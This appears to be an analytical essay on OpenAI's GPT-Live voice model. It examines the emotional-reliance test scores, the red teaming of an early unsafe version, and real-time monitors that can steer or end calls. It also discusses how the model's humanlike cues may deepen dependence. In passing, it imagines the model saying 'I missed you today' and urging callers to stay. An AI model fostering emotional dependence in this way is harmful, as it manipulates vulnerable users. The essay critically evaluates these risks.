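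Starting with text was reasonable in one respect, since most of the visible grief over GPT-4o seems to have come from people who typed. But it left the voice product that OpenAI had warned about without a published test. OpenAI released scores for emotional reliance in spoken conversations in July 2026 and described those evaluations as "newly developed".

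## GPT-Live and the first published tests of emotional reliance in voice

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI made GPT-Live the default voice in ChatGPT and published scores for how well its voice models handle emotional reliance. On prompts from real voice conversations, the new model for paying users scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the Advanced Voice Mode model it replaced. On artificial prompts, the new model scored 0.91 and the old one 0.72. The drop on real prompts may be due to chance, but OpenAI didn't publish enough information for outsiders to check.

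### A voice that listens while it talks

GPT-Live comes in two versions, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. Both are full-duplex, so they take in sound even while speaking. OpenAI says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

If someone said "I went to see my dad today, and..." and then paused for four seconds, Advanced Voice Mode would probably have treated the silence as the end of the turn and started talking. GPT-Live can wait, perhaps with a quiet "mhmm", until the person continues.

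When a question needs a web search or long reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a larger text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and can keep chatting until the answer comes back.

ChatGPT has 150 million weekly voice and dictation users, and OpenAI lists telling bedtime stories and chatting on the way to work among the things they do with it. These uses are quite different from the "tool for work" that one of its researchers had described the year before.

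### Which humanlike cues became stronger

The 2024 warning started from the idea that audio makes talking to a model more like talking to a person. OpenAI advertised GPT-Live in nearly the same terms, saying it feels "much more like having a real conversation".

The listening sounds are probably the most important addition. Linguists call them backchannels, the small noises a listener makes without taking over the conversation. Between people, "mhmm" shows that somebody is paying attention, and OpenAI says GPT-Live makes such sounds "so you know it's following along". The sounds are useful because silence on a call could mean that the connection has dropped. They also make people feel heard while they are still confiding something. Advanced Voice Mode couldn't do this because it had to wait for them to finish.

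GPT-Live's ability to wait through pauses may matter too. A voice that interrupts whenever you hesitate reminds you that it is a machine. Templeton and colleagues found that long gaps in conversation made strangers feel less connected but made friends feel more connected. If that carries over to machines, silences might feel awkward to a new user but companionable to someone who talks to the voice every night.

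OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that a model that completes tasks and remembers its user could encourage dependence. GPT-Live still remembers its users, and it can complete much harder tasks than its predecessor by handing work to GPT-5.5.

GPT-Live's ability to interrupt the user is a more ambiguous change, because it makes the model less deferential than those OpenAI worried about in 2024 but also more like a person.

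OpenAI tested whether people liked GPT-Live. Raters held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the old and new voices, and strongly preferred both versions of GPT-Live. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. This is good evidence that the product is more enjoyable, but ten minutes is far too short to tell whether anyone would come to depend on it. The 2025 trial with MIT doesn't answer that question either, because both of its voices still spoke in turns.

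### Was this really the first such test?

OpenAI's earlier documents on Advanced Voice Mode contain no comparable test, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI gave no score for emotional reliance in the GPT-4o card. Its March 2025 studies covered voice but didn't check replies against a standard, and the test it created in October 2025 covered only text models.

The first published emotional reliance score for Advanced Voice Mode therefore came almost two years after the first subscribers began talking to it, in the system card for its successor. OpenAI may have run private tests before then.

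### Red teaming before the safeguards existed

Red teaming of GPT-Live began very early, on a version with no safety training. Testers inside and outside the company then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. They worked in several languages and covered subjects including childlike voices, impersonation, self-harm, scams and emotional reliance. OpenAI left out the finished product's filters and monitors, which was sensible because a good filter can hide problems in the model.

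Based on the early results, OpenAI chose to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. It found that the untrained model already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. In 2024, by contrast, it had a safeguard against voice imitation but none against emotional reliance.

This is the clearest public evidence that concern about emotional reliance changed how OpenAI built a voice model. The company named the risk, looked for it before release, and cited its findings as the reason for extra work.

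However, OpenAI didn't describe what the early model did wrong, explain what it changed in training, or give scores from before and after. The model might have told testers that it loved them, or only agreed too readily when they criticized their friends. OpenAI concluded that the later rounds had shown its mitigations to be "robust", which seems strong given that the model then scored 0.82 on real prompts.

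### Stepping in during a call

OpenAI has automated systems check both sides of a voice conversation as it happens, because the voice may be halfway through a sentence before a problem is apparent, whereas a company can check a written reply before anyone sees it. If the systems detect something potentially unsafe, they can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call.

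OpenAI wrote that it had built the new protections for teenagers and for high-risk conversations because voice conversations happen in real time. The technology news site Thurrott instead linked the protections to the fact that the voice sounds "even more human".

They are also better suited to self-harm than to dependence. A mention of suicide is something definite for the system to detect, but a nightly chat about football contains no such signal, however dependent the caller has become. Interrupting could also make things worse if it cuts off someone who has just admitted to having nobody else to talk to. Steering is more promising because it could stop the model partway through "I missed you today", before it asks the caller to stay. OpenAI hasn't said whether the system does this.

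In the launch post, OpenAI announced "longer-term measurement and post-launch monitoring focused on emotional reliance", the most suitable of its measures for a harm that develops slowly. This was close to the research the company had promised in 2024, but it was now tied to a particular release. OpenAI still gave no date for publishing results and did not say what finding would make it change the voice.

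### Two tests, two different answers

For the first test, OpenAI took recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations and removed personal details. It picked cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal answers, then had the old and new models reply. For the second test, it used its safety policies to generate prompts about rare and difficult situations, then turned them into speech.

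OpenAI reported these scores, among others. Each score is presumably the share of replies that don't break the policy, as in the text tests. "AVM" is Advanced Voice Mode, and "AVM mini" is its smaller version.

| Prompts | Risk | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Real | Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
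| Real | Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Real | Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic | Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic | Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Synthetic | Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Synthetic | Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

GPT-Live-1 failed on emotional reliance 9% of the time on synthetic prompts, down from 28% for its predecessor. On real prompts, the failure rate rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI called this a "slight regression", which is fair for a rise of six percentage points but less so given that the failure rate rose by half. For free users, the old and new small models both failed 22% of the time on real prompts.

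Emotional reliance was the only risk for which GPT-Live-1 scored below its predecessor on real prompts. That's disappointing because OpenAI had chosen it as one of the areas to work on, especially since the score for self-harm, another of those areas, improved a good deal.

OpenAI's explanation for the different results is believable. The synthetic prompts are written to present clear risks. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards replies it shouldn't give. OpenAI says failures in real conversations can be subtler and less severe, but still matter.

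Emotional reliance is a risk where this would show. "Tell me you love me and that I don't need anyone else" is easy to recognise as a risky request, but the risk is harder to spot when somebody has talked for twenty minutes about a divorce and then asks whether they can skip lunch with their sister tomorrow and talk to ChatGPT instead. A model could learn OpenAI's policy well enough to handle the first request and still give a warm, harmful answer to the second. The synthetic prompts also came from OpenAI's safety policies, which presumably guided the training too, so some improvement on those prompts was to be expected.

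The real prompts are therefore the better guide to how GPT-Live treats people who are becoming attached to it, and GPT-Live didn't improve on those prompts.

### Could the drop be chance?

OpenAI says the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, meaning a gap this size could fairly easily appear even if the two models were equally good. Whether that is right depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI didn't publish.

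If the two models answered separate, independent sets of *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance tends to move it) would be:

√[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / *n*] = √(0.2532 / *n*)

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A gap of 0.06 needs about 270 prompts per model to reach that level. If OpenAI used a calculation like this one, it presumably had fewer prompts.

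How much the difference between the two scores matters depends on the number of prompts. With 50 prompts, Advanced Voice Mode would have failed six times and GPT-Live-1 nine times, and three extra failures would be little cause for concern. With 500 prompts, the failures would number 60 and 90, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that the models are equally safe. With 100 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval would run from GPT-Live-1 being about four points better to about 16 points worse. OpenAI would have needed around 550 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of six points. It could probably have found that many, because it had estimated that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of emotional attachment. At that rate, two million shared messages would contain about 600,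 though not all would be hard cases.

OpenAI probably gave both models the same prompts, which complicates the sum. What counts then is how often one model failed and the other didn't. Take 200 prompts, with 24 failures for Advanced Voice Mode and 36 for GPT-Live-1:

- If they failed together on 20 prompts, the old model failed alone on 4 and the new one on 16. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time.
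- If they failed together on only 4, the old model failed alone on 20 and the new one on 32. Chance would do that about 13% of the time.

So the first result would be significant and the second would not, even though the scores and the number of prompts were the same. Outsiders would also need to know the overlap, and OpenAI could have given both numbers in a sentence.

OpenAI compared two pairs of models on real prompts, scoring each pair on six risks. Across the 12 comparisons, six scores rose, four stayed the same and two fell. A fall or two is unremarkable among that many comparisons. On the other hand, OpenAI built the test around the old model's weak spots, which should have favoured GPT-Live-1, yet GPT-Live-1 scored lower.

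Advanced Voice Mode scored as high as 0.88, even though the cases were chosen because it had handled them poorly. An answer can be less than ideal without breaking a rule, and OpenAI tested the latest version of the old model, which may have improved since the original conversations.

The improvement on synthetic prompts is better supported. A rise from 0.72 to 0.91 would be statistically significant even with only about 30 independent prompts per model, so GPT-Live-1 very probably got better at the obvious cases. On real conversations, it may have stayed about the same or become somewhat worse, and there's little sign that it improved.

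### What the scores leave out

OpenAI selected difficult cases and warns that the results don't reflect the rates in everyday use, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of GPT-Live's replies, or even 18% of its replies to lonely people, encourage dependence. For GPT-5.1, a text model, the company had also published a comparison from live conversations. The GPT-Live card includes nothing similar, so the public can't tell whether bad replies became more or less common after the switch.

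OpenAI doesn't describe any grading of tone either, and its tests of GPT-4o didn't include it. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI says that the models received audio. For the real prompts, it isn't clear what they received. OpenAI says that it transcribed the recordings, generated a response and evaluated it, which could mean that the models received only a transcript, without sounds such as sobbing.

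This matters more for GPT-Live than for GPT-4o because the new features are the "mhmm", the well-timed silence and the easy back-and-forth. OpenAI's description of the tests gives no indication that it scored any of these. As described, a voice that says "mhmm" while a user cries would get the same score as one that waits and then gives the same answer.

Like the text tests, these score replies and don't follow users over time. That would take something like the promised monitoring, or another trial.

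### Why release it with a lower score?

There is no public sign that the emotional reliance result delayed or changed GPT-Live. OpenAI hadn't announced a pass mark, and its release thresholds covered other dangers.

Releasing GPT-Live-1 was still defensible. Keeping Advanced Voice Mode as the default would have left paying users with a model that failed on self-harm in 11% of the real test cases, compared with 4% for GPT-Live-1. The older model also scored much worse on illicit behaviour, at 0.74 against 0.97. A bad answer about suicide can do irreversible harm in one conversation. If OpenAI had to choose between these improvements and avoiding a possible small decline on emotional reliance, it chose reasonably.

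If OpenAI was unsure whether the six-point difference was real, it could have collected more prompts before making the new voice the default for everyone. It could also have kept the new safety training but left out some of the humanlike touches, such as saying "mhmm", until the monitoring had produced results. The improvement on self-harm presumably didn't depend on those touches.

OpenAI was more candid in the system card than in the launch post. In the system card, it names the regression and gives the numbers, which it could have avoided by publishing only the synthetic test. In the launch post, which far more people will have read, it says that GPT-Live did as well as or better than Advanced Voice Mode "across nearly all of the areas we evaluated", but doesn't name the exceptions.

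In 2024, OpenAI gave emotional reliance six paragraphs and no test. By the release of GPT-Live, it was a priority in training, with two published scores and a monitoring programme. OpenAI still made the voice more humanlike, and released it with a lower score on the test that most resembled real life. How readers judge this record depends on what they think a test is for. OpenAI was using this one to find weaknesses and report on them, and there is no evidence that any score would have stopped the release.

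### Other companies' voices, and GPT-Live-1.1

On 10 September OpenAI let other companies build on GPT-Live-1. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers can set the voice's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions, and the model performs better over long sessions. The language-learning company Speak found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with earlier turn-based systems. An executive at Yelp said that callers had begun "speaking fuller, more natural sentences" to its telephone assistant. This is a customer's endorsement without figures, but it is what you'd expect if people were treating the voice more like a person.

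A developer could use the same controls to make a brisk booking agent or a devoted companion. The July scores are little guide to how the companion would affect users, because OpenAI set up its tests to match ChatGPT. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to other companies' products, but cost may be a more immediate restraint. At OpenAI's price of five cents a minute, an hour of conversation every night would cost about $90 a month, before the developer pays for the text model behind the voice.

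Plus and Pro subscribers have had a newer ChatGPT voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, since 15 October, and OpenAI opened it to developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. It describes practical improvements, such as recognising letters and numbers more reliably and following instructions better. OpenAI lists a separate system card for this model, so the 0.82 from July shouldn't be taken as the score of the voice those subscribers now use.

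Better instruction-following could reduce or increase emotional reliance. The model might follow OpenAI's guidance against encouraging dependence more closely, but it might also be more convincing when a user asks it to play a partner who can't bear to say goodnight.
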